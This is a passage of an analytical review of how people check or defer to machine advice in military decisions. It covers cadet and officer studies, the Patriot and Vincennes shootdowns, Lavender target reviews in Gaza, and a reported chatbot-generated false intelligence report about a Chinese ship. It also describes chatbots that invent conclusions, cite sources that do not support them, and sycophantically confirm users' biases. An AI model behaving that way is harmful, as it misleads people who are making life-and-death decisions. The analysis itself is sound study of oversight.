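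Selection is another possible explanation. West Point chooses its students from people who want a military career, and they might have resisted wrong advice just as well on the day they arrived. The cadets were 72 percent male and 59 percent had an education in science or engineering, compared with 43 and 36 percent of the public sample. The public sample also included young people from eight countries besides the United States, and the regression doesn't adjust for nationality.

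The course incentive is probably less important. The course director invited the cadets by email and offered bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total for finishing, regardless of accuracy, so the reward gave them no direct reason to think harder. An invitation from the director of a compulsory course might still have led them to think harder.

Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6 percent completed the survey, and they may have been more conscientious or more interested in AI than the rest. But for the whole class to be as easily misled as the public, the non-respondents would have had to follow wrong advice about 26 percent of the time, roughly three times the respondents' rate. Non-response could have exaggerated the difference between cadets and the public, but it is unlikely to have created all of it.

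The three-year gap between the surveys is harder to dismiss. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by May 2025 many students had seen a chatbot make up an answer. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on current technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point addresses people's ability to do the task but not their willingness to believe an algorithm. The second is hard to apply to university students under 25, who are among the heaviest users of chatbots. Repeating the survey with American civilian students would settle much of this question.

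The survey gives fairly good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than these civilians, but weak evidence about why. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result in its headline, since the experiment did not train anyone. Horowitz was more careful, telling Defense One that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' education is probably not representative of the military now. Comparing new cadets with final-year cadets would be a better test of training, and randomly assigning a course on AI errors would be better still.

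### Military personnel in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to a real targeting decision. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

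Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticizes legal scholars for repeatedly assuming, without testing it, that soldiers will defer to AI. He also warns against concluding too much from a single study.

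The result is good evidence that soldiers do not generally prefer machine advice to human advice, but weaker evidence about whether they check the advice they get. Someone who approves 60 percent of strikes on a human officer's word and 50 percent on the system's may not have examined the evidence in either case. Preferring the human is also not necessarily algorithm aversion in the strict sense. An officer who suspects that the system counts civilians badly has good reason to hesitate over a strike that might kill many of them.

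The effect of extra detail is similarly ambiguous. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features lead to more thoughtful evaluation as well as less aversion. But if the details come from the same outdated data as the recommendation, they will only make a wrong target look better supported.

Experts showed a similar reluctance in an experiment described by the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff. People who did not consider themselves experts accepted an AI agent's recommendations more readily when it presented them differently each time, and they seem to have done so deliberately. Experienced professionals became more accurate with an agent that gave better explanations, but they engaged with the more sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how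 either group would treat a proposed target.

### What officers say they trust

Other surveys ask officers about their attitudes without giving them a task. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose graduates help shape military policy and strategy. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge many descriptions of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same project, mentions nine features covering how a military uses the system, what results it produces and who oversees it.

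The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left a human some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success, and trusted a system more if it was subject to international oversight. Rank made only a limited difference. Lushenko concludes that these findings contradict the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. He also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers considered largely the same factors.

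Lushenko and Robert Sparrow had earlier surveyed American cadets about AI in future wars. Kahn and colleagues summarise the work as showing that such respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. All these answers describe what officers and cadets think they should require of a system. They can help anyone deciding which systems the military will accept, but they cannot show what an officer will do with the fortieth recommendation of a night shift. The students Dzindolet studied used automated aids differently from how they had rated them.

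### Deference to advice and the checking of sources

The aircraft task leaves out most of what an intelligence analyst would do to verify a target. Respondents had no second photograph, radar track or earlier report to open. They could only weigh the advice against their impression of an aircraft they had seen for a few seconds. The example screen in the appendix to the West Point paper appears to show only the recommendation, the respondent's first answer and the two possible final answers. The task therefore measures deference to advice, but not whether people would check independent evidence if they had it. Bahner's experiment could measure such checking because it logged which readings people opened.

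People in the survey also commit to an answer before seeing the algorithm's, unlike users of most targeting software. Some designers recommend this sequence as a remedy for automation bias. Someone who would defend her own answer against an algorithm's label might accept the same label without question if a targeting display showed it first, so the survey probably underestimates deference to such displays.

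Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot detect omission errors, because every respondent has to judge every aircraft before any advice arrives. In a closer test of source checking, officers would receive a target folder containing an AI recommendation, a recent photograph that contradicts it and an older database entry that supports it, and researchers would record which items the officers opened before approving the strike.

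## Air defence accidents and target review in Gaza

American air defence crews have had to make the same judgement as respondents in the aircraft survey, but with live missiles, and their mistakes in 1988 and 2003 killed 293 people. Investigators could question those crews, and in the 1988 case they also had a second-by-second recording of the ship's data. Much less is known about how Israeli officers reviewed targets in Gaza, because most of the evidence is anonymous testimony that the Israeli military disputes.

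### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a summary of the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew thought they were firing at an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so a real one would have threatened the crew.

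The crew saw only the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, apparently coming straight at them, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. To test the classification, they could send a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder, a radio device, should answer automatically. They got no reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working. A missile would not have replied either, so the crew could not tell from the silence whether the symbol represented a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

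FlightGlobal also says the battery was operating in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was working largely cut off from other units, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily compare the track with a wider picture of the airspace.

The inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. The training covered threats in general but not how to recognise false alarms. The computer's criteria were also too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the accident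 had no single cause.

On 2 April another Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, this time because the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to a 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, the board blamed a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and criticised the displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy. It also found that the Army preferred the automatic mode for its speed. A later researcher quoted in the brief argued that a semi-automatic system run by poorly trained people is in effect fully automatic.

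Jovchevski and colleagues criticise the operators more severely, writing that the operators followed the system's classification although they had noticed that some displays were wrong. But operators who know that a display is sometimes wrong may still have no evidence that it is wrong about a particular track. Mary Cummings, whose 2004 paper Jovchevski and colleagues cite for the incidents, wrote that operators had only about ten seconds to veto the computer's decision.

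Orders or lack of time mainly explain the error in the Tornado case. The aircraft's transponder was silent and communications were poor, so the Patriot crew had almost no independent evidence. Their one remaining check was to wait and see whether the track changed course, but their training discouraged waiting, and it could have killed them if the track had been a real missile. They may also have trusted the computer too much, but this case cannot show it.

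The F/A-18 case is harder to classify because the board's findings concern the whole Patriot system, so they don't establish what evidence the people who fired could have consulted, or how much time they had to do so.

### What Aegis displayed on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

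| | Recorded by the ship's systems | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Aircraft type | Not determined by the sensors | F-14 fighter |

The Navy's record supports Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but not their statement that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Civilian aircraft use Mode III, but military aircraft can send it too, and Fogarty called it the least reliable of the codes for identification. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the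 type of aircraft". The crew therefore had no correct identification from Aegis to reject.

The airliner was labelled an F-14 because the sailor responsible for identification misread a separate indicator, which displayed transponder replies from a selected area. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area did not move with it, and he left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The indicator then briefly showed Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty's team concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far.

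The sailor announced a possible F-14. The tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft's transponder again and got only Mode III, but the label stayed. Another operator then attached "F-14" to the track on the large screens that the captain used. Anyone who looked at them now saw the crew's guess displayed as part of the Aegis picture. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, described the result as "a positive, authoritative identification".

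Captain Will Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an F-14 was approaching, and Less agreed that Rogers could fire if the aircraft ignored further warnings. Less had no usable live data link to the ship, so he relied on the same mistaken reading as Rogers.

Some people did consult other evidence. The identification sailor checked the airline timetable, which listed the flight, but the flight had taken off 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, adds in *The Fog of War* that the room was dark and that time zone differences made the timetable confusing. Another officer noticed the aircraft climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

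### The report that the aircraft was descending

Rogers received the correct altitude until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The large screens could not show altitude, but individual consoles could. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had a console directly in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

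Navy accounts differ on the source of the false reports. Fogarty's team suggested that the coordinator had confused range with altitude or that listeners had mistaken range figures for altitudes. Medical specialists who advised the team thought that stress might have led him to make the evidence fit the attack he expected. Cox attributes the reports to a change in track numbers. Vincennes had first labelled the airliner 4474, but the computer then adopted 4131, the number used by the frigate USS Sides, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received a correct description of the jet instead of the airliner.

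The US Department of Defense timeline offers some support for Cox's explanation, which is plausible but not proven by the published data. Two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator on Vincennes briefly selected track number 4474 and saw an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots the crew reported and well above the airliner's recorded speed, but the published data do not show whether this aircraft was descending. Fogarty's team ruled out a different numbering fault, in which two aircraft carry the same number at the same time.

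Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe thought altitude alone was unlikely to have changed the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. Crist sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, but the secretary of defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

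The adviser had contrary evidence in front of him and enough time to glance at it, but did not look. He failed to verify, but this was neither automation bias, because he was trusting a colleague, nor algorithm aversion, because he never looked at the reading. For Rogers, lack of time is the more convincing explanation. He learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and during that time one of his guns jammed and the ship turned so sharply that equipment fell off the desks.

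The identification sailor's mistake comes closer to automation bias. He accepted the code on his indicator even though the main system held only Mode III for the same aircraft. But it is unclear whether he saw the discrepancy and ignored it or never compared the two. He also recalled the Mode III code as 6675, while the system recorded 6760, so his testimony is weak evidence of what he looked at.

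The clearest sign of excessive trust in the technology came from another ship. Commander David Carlson of USS Sides saw the aircraft climbing and detected no signals typical of an F-14. According to the US Naval Institute, he thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner but did not tell Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis system, whose display he could not see, had given the crew a better picture than his.

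### Lavender and the 20-second reviews

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. In it, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described an AI system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the investigation, officers mainly checked that the target was a man. Sources said the military had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

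Checking only whether a target is male would catch few mistakes, however much time and care reviewers took. Suppose 100 people on a list of 1,000 are not militants, and 5 of those 100 are women. The check would remove the 5 women and leave the 95 men. To identify those men as non-militants, a reviewer would need independent evidence of what each had done.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described its software as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. That requirement does not show how long the examinations took or what evidence analysts consulted, so the officers' testimony could be accurate about some units even if the rule existed.

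Later reporting puts more responsibility on commanders, who accepted the confidence thresholds and the rules for reviewing targets. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A second piece matters most when the first is wrong or comes from the same source as Lavender's data.

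A confidence threshold is the score above which the software puts someone on the list. Suppose that 10,000 people score above a strict threshold and 5 percent of them are marked wrongly, which makes 500 mistakes. If commanders then lower the threshold to get more targets, they might add another 10,000 people, of whom 25 percent are marked wrongly. The total rises sixfold, to 3,000 mistakes, although the reviewers and the software work as before. A 10 percent error rate measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the error rate at another.

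Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the Gaza target reviews were not a case of automation bias if reviewers had too little time to verify the targets or to act on what they found, although some commentators have used the term. They would call the resulting deaths wrongful or malicious misuse of the system. Their argument is sound if reviewers did lack that time, and it puts the responsibility on whoever set the pace. A commander who approves a list knowing that one target in ten is wrong has accepted those mistakes and was not misled by the software.

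It is less certain that the reviewers had no time. The officer who described the 20-second reviews also said he did dozens of them a day, and even 100 would take only about 33 minutes. The testimony does not establish whether he had many other duties, was pressed by superiors to move on, or was free to look longer and saw no reason to. In the last case, automation bias could be part of the explanation.

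The errors could have come from a pace set by orders, from automation bias or from checking targets against the data Lavender had already used, and the cause may have differed between units. Nobody can tell which without records of what material each reviewer could open, how long he kept it open and what happened to reviewers who slowed down.

### Why these cases are weak evidence of how often people check

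Investigators of an accident know how it ended, which makes some facts look more important than they did at the time. Readers of the Vincennes report know that the aircraft was an airliner, so the fact that it was climbing stands out. Rogers knew that the aircraft had not answered repeated warnings, was heading towards him and had taken off from an airfield where Iran had recently stationed F-14s. A fair test of his judgement would give other officers the same information without telling them the outcome.

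Fogarty's team could reconstruct what many of the console operators on Vincennes did, but not what Rogers, his air-threat adviser or the tactical action officer did at their own positions, so the recordings cannot show what the three people closest to the decision were looking at. The crew's memories are not a reliable substitute. Several members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and one said he had not been able to get it "out of my mind". The airliner passed through that altitude only when it was falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

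The organisation under investigation may also control what the public learns. Cox writes that the first public version of Fogarty's report left out the fact that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong.

Mistakes that somebody catches rarely lead to an investigation. In June 1988 another American warship, USS Halyburton, challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly hit another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers formally protested, and the US Department of Defense report mentions the incident. Without the near-collision, there might be no public record of the challenge.

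Without a count of the errors that crews caught, nobody can calculate how often they missed one. The two fatal Patriot shootdowns in 2003 would represent a failure rate of 4 percent if crews faced 50 false classifications and rejected the other 48, but 100 percent if they faced only those two. The accounts of the shootdowns are consistent with either figure. The record of the American missile-warning officers of 1979 and 1980 is unusual because the Senate report also counted the conferences at which they handled routine data correctly.

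Abraham's six anonymous officers gave first-hand accounts that deserve to be taken seriously, especially since they might have risked punishment by giving their names. But they were not a random sample of reviewers. People troubled by what they did may be more willing to talk to a journalist, while those who did worse may have more reason to stay silent. If the officers are telling the truth, some reviews took 20 seconds, but six interviews cannot establish what share did. A random sample of the military's review logs could provide that figure, but the military has not published one.

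## Intelligence reports written with chatbots

In the air defence cases, the machine's output appeared on a screen as a symbol or a reading. The mistake about the Chinese ship reached commanders in a written intelligence report, and they apparently did not know that a machine had helped produce it. Lillis and Cohen reported the mistake on CNN on 18 September 2026, several months after it happened. They relied on four unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions.

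### How the false report came about

An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined it with open sources and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials treated the report as regular intelligence.

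Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that US forces moved to intercept the ship, according to four of CNN's sources. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

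News organisations that retold the story differ on how the chatbot got the intercepts. Hindustan Times writes that the bot itself "fused" open sources with signals intelligence in government holdings. The Indian Express writes that the analyst entered the intercepts. If the chatbot retrieved them, it was connected to a classified database, which suggests it was a government system, and the analyst may never have read them. If the analyst supplied them, the analyst already had the evidence needed to question the answer.

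The table shows what each group could probably see. The entry for the late reviewers is based partly on NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), which says they examined the underlying information.

| Reader | Original intelligence | Chatbot's inference | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Had the reporting on the manifest; may not have read the intercepts | Saw the answer, but not necessarily what it was based on | Knew |
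| Officials who received the report | Probably saw only what the report passed on | Saw it as an ordinary finding | Apparently did not know |
| Boarding teams and aircrews | Probably did not see it | Probably received only the conclusion | Apparently did not know |
| Late reviewers | Reportedly went back to it | Recognised it as a mistake | Discovered it |

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the incident "would appear to be a textbook example" of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who knew the answer came from a machine, but the officials didn't know that software had drawn the conclusion, so they could not have been deferring to software. They trusted a colleague's report, much as the air-threat adviser on the Vincennes trusted what his shipmates called out. Training them to be sceptical of chatbots would have made no difference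 unless they had also known that a chatbot was involved.

### What the standard format concealed

An invented example shows how a guess can end up in a report as fact. Suppose a ship's manifest lists forty crates of high-strength aluminium tubes. An analyst asks a chatbot what they are for, and it answers that such tubes are consistent with parts for uranium centrifuges. That is true, but they are also consistent with bicycle frames and aircraft parts. The analyst then asks for a formatted report, and its first line states that the ship is carrying centrifuge components. A date, a reference number and the name of the command that supplied the manifest appear below that line.

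Everything in that report except the first line could be correct. A reader who checks the manifest will find that it exists and lists forty crates of tubes. The error is in the inference from tubes to centrifuges, which no source contains. If the author had written the report without a chatbot, the reader could at least have asked them why the tubes were not for bicycles. Here the author might have no answer, because the chatbot made the inference.

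Analysts have made this mistake without AI. The 2002 estimate that relied on Curveball also judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, and investigators later concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. But specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed at the time, and the estimate recorded their dissent, so a careful reader could see that the identification was in dispute. A chatbot's report will contain no dissent unless the analyst asks a specialist for an opinion.

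Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, made a comparison similar to Keating's. She said there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of its sources.

The analyst's second use of AI was one the Pentagon encourages. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* reports that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for the whole department, he said it would let people "conduct deep research" and "format documents". IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* reports that in July 2026, some months after the incident, a Pentagon team in Hawaii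 was helping sailors automate operational reporting and prepare briefings. Using software to format a report is sensible if someone has already checked the content.

### What nobody has made public

CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick", so a government tool would not necessarily read manifests more accurately, though it would keep secrets better.

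CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false", which could mean that the cargo was harmless or only that it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Without knowing what the cargo was, outsiders cannot judge how hard the mistake was to spot. A specialist might have needed anywhere from ten seconds to a day of research to reject it, depending on the item on the manifest. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that the ship's name and the exact date are not public, so outsiders cannot look up the voyage.

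The largest gap in what is known is how the analyst checked the chatbot's answer, if at all. The analyst may have accepted it at once, or asked only the chatbot to confirm it. A superior may have wanted the report within the hour. Accepting the answer at once is the only clear case of automation bias, and only if the analyst had enough time and evidence to check it.

It is also unclear why anyone rechecked the intelligence. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", and Perfil says officials found inconsistencies when they reviewed the original data. Keating, however, writes that CNN's report does not establish how the error was discovered, so both details are best treated as unconfirmed. The reason matters because a routine check before boarding a foreign ship would mean that a planned safeguard worked, though very late, whereas if one officer happened to recognise the material,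 the next false report may get through.

### Responses from Congress

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded within days in a letter that IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported on 22 September. They asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the ship incident and the strike on the school in Minab. They also asked whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had stayed secret.

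Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes the senators as saying that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, but one could require someone to check an AI-generated inference against independent evidence before anyone uses it to justify force.

The following month, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the near-miss in a letter to President Trump about his own use of chatbots. They asked for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

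None of this confirms CNN's account. The senators cited "a public report", and Gulf News notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. The senators' letter also says that Special Operations Command Pacific disseminated the false report, whereas the news accounts say that the command supplied the underlying intelligence. Counting CNN, a dozen retellings and two congressional letters as separate confirmations would be the kind of mistake that circular reporting causes, because there is still only one investigation, by two journalists, with four sources who may or may not have learned of the events separately.

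An inspector general could settle much of this by reading the chatbot's log, if it still exists. The National Archives has told agencies to keep AI inputs and results as records when they rely on them for decisions or official business. But according to FedScoop, each agency decides when a chatbot conversation is a record and when it is only a personal convenience. The analyst's exchange should count as a record, since it led to an armed operation.

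### Reports of other errors and of pressure for speed

One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools spread. Such plausible but false output is usually called a hallucination. The claim is believable, but it comes from one unnamed person and does not include a count of the errors. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many chatbot-assisted reports were right.

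The agencies had known of the risk for years. In 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend" (Fortune, 2024). By then thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that writes annotated summaries of open-source material.

Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly. Ynetnews quotes one source as saying that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". If a chatbot drafts in five minutes a report that used to take two hours, a supervisor who counts reports may expect many more per shift without setting aside any of the saved time for checking.

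The same officials worry that younger analysts, who are used to chatbots, will trust them too readily. The evidence from the experiments that youth is to blame is mixed, since more experienced airline pilots missed more of the automation's failures than less experienced ones did. Older officials may also notice younger colleagues' mistakes more easily than their own.

### How often citations support the text

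Chatbots can be made to cite their sources, but recent tests of commercial chatbots suggest that readers still need to check those citations. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, compared models' answers to medical questions with the sources the models cited. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, the cited sources did not support about 30 percent of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

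For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 percent of the answers.

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar (2025) tested a simpler task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, giving eight chatbots passages from news articles and asking for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots got more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries wrong, although an ordinary Google search for each passage returned the article in the first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times.

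These studies used tools from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do considerably better. None of the studies tested the tools on classified material. Intelligence files might well be harder for the tools to handle, because they contain aliases, fragments of speech and deliberate lies.

Readers seldom notice such faults because they seldom open the sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link in it only 1 percent of the time. Most were probably not trying to verify anything, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often analysts would click. The paid participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment clicked the search link far more often, but still for a minority of statements. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for an intelligence agency, though any agency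 whose software records clicks could calculate it.

Checking a few citations can expose problems in a report when errors are common. Suppose the sources fail to support six of a report's 20 cited statements. A reviewer who checks two citations at random has a 52 percent chance of finding at least one error, and checking five raises the chance to 87 percent. If only one citation is bad, checking five gives just a 25 percent chance of finding it. It is better to start with the statement the operation depends on than to pick citations at random. For the Chinese ship, that statement was the identification of the cargo, and the reviewer would have had to check whether it came from any source or only from the chatbot.

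### Andrew Moore's 15,000 supporting items

A chatbot can mislead an analyst even if every item it returns is genuine and every citation is accurate. Andrew Moore, US Central Command's first AI adviser, gave an example in an interview published in November 2026. Someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. He asks an AI system for evidence that supports the idea instead of testing it. Within seconds he has 15,000 items that seem to support it, but the house may still be the wrong target.

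The example comes from a Persian account by Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-linked news agency with an obvious interest in making American targeting look reckless. The agency's own commentary adds that many of the items might come from one source. But the example is valid regardless of who repeats it, and even if all 15,000 items are independent.

Suppose a command holds ten million records about a town, including vehicle sightings, phone calls and visits. If 0.15 percent of them could be read as signs of military activity at any given house, a search for evidence that a house is a command post will return 15,000 items whether it is a command post or a bakery. The number depends on the size of the database and how loosely the system defines evidence, so an analyst who gave the house a 1 percent chance of being a command post before the search should still give it 1 percent afterwards.

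She could find out by running the same request on a hundred ordinary houses. If most of them also return about 15,000 items, the result is worthless. If only five do, and nearly every known command post does, the result is about 20 times as likely for a command post as for an ordinary house. That would raise her estimate from 1 percent to about 17 percent, which justifies more surveillance but not a strike. She should also ask for evidence against her suspicion, such as records showing that the pickup belongs to a baker.

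Chatbots may make one-sided questions more dangerous by agreeing with the person who asks. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper from February which found that such "sycophantic" AI gives people false confidence and isolates them within their existing biases. In another interview, in October, Moore advised using the time AI saves for human judgement, and examining the chain of evidence and independent sources before a final decision.

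The wording of the question could matter in the case of the ship too. Asking what a material is normally used for invites a list of industries, while asking whether it could be part of a nuclear weapons programme may produce an accurate "yes" for many ordinary goods. Neither CNN nor Congress has published what the analyst typed.

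## Screens and tools that keep people checking

Designers of an approval screen can change which evidence a reviewer sees first, how long she needs to open the rest, and whether she can approve a target without opening any of it. They cannot give her evidence that nobody has collected. Much of the research on their methods was done with online workers and in hospitals, so its figures are only a rough guide to the effects in a targeting cell.

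### Judging before the advice appears

One approach makes people think about the question before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this on 199 online workers. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate, which was in the photograph, and suggested replacing something else.

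Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. A comparison group had no AI. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Extra step first |
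|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. When the researchers counted the replacement as well as the ingredient, the extra steps lowered agreement with wrong suggestions only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The three steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment is not evidence for preferring the 30-second wait to a button.

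People were almost as accurate overall with an extra step as without one, which suggests that the steps also led them to reject some good advice. The rounded averages imply that people given good advice were right about 72 percent of the time if they saw it immediately and 67 percent if they had to complete a step first. That difference is a rough estimate and may be partly noise. If it is real, and the same rates held for a tool that was wrong only 2 percent of the time, the extra step would cause about 13 mistakes on good advice for each additional wrong suggestion that people corrected. A command might accept that if the 13 mistakes delayed strikes and the correction prevented a strike on a school.

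People's opinions of the system were a poor guide to its value. Participants who liked and trusted it more did worse when it was wrong. The extra steps helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who do not.

A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 targets would take more than eight hours of staff time and give the reviewer no new information. Having her enter her own judgement before seeing the tool's advice takes as long as she needs to judge the target, but it records what she thought without the tool. This fails if she learns to enter any answer just to reveal the advice, or if she already knows the official label. An officer who has read that a building belongs to a naval base will probably start by answering "military", so the screen has to hide the label as well as the recommendation.

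### Confidence as a graded value

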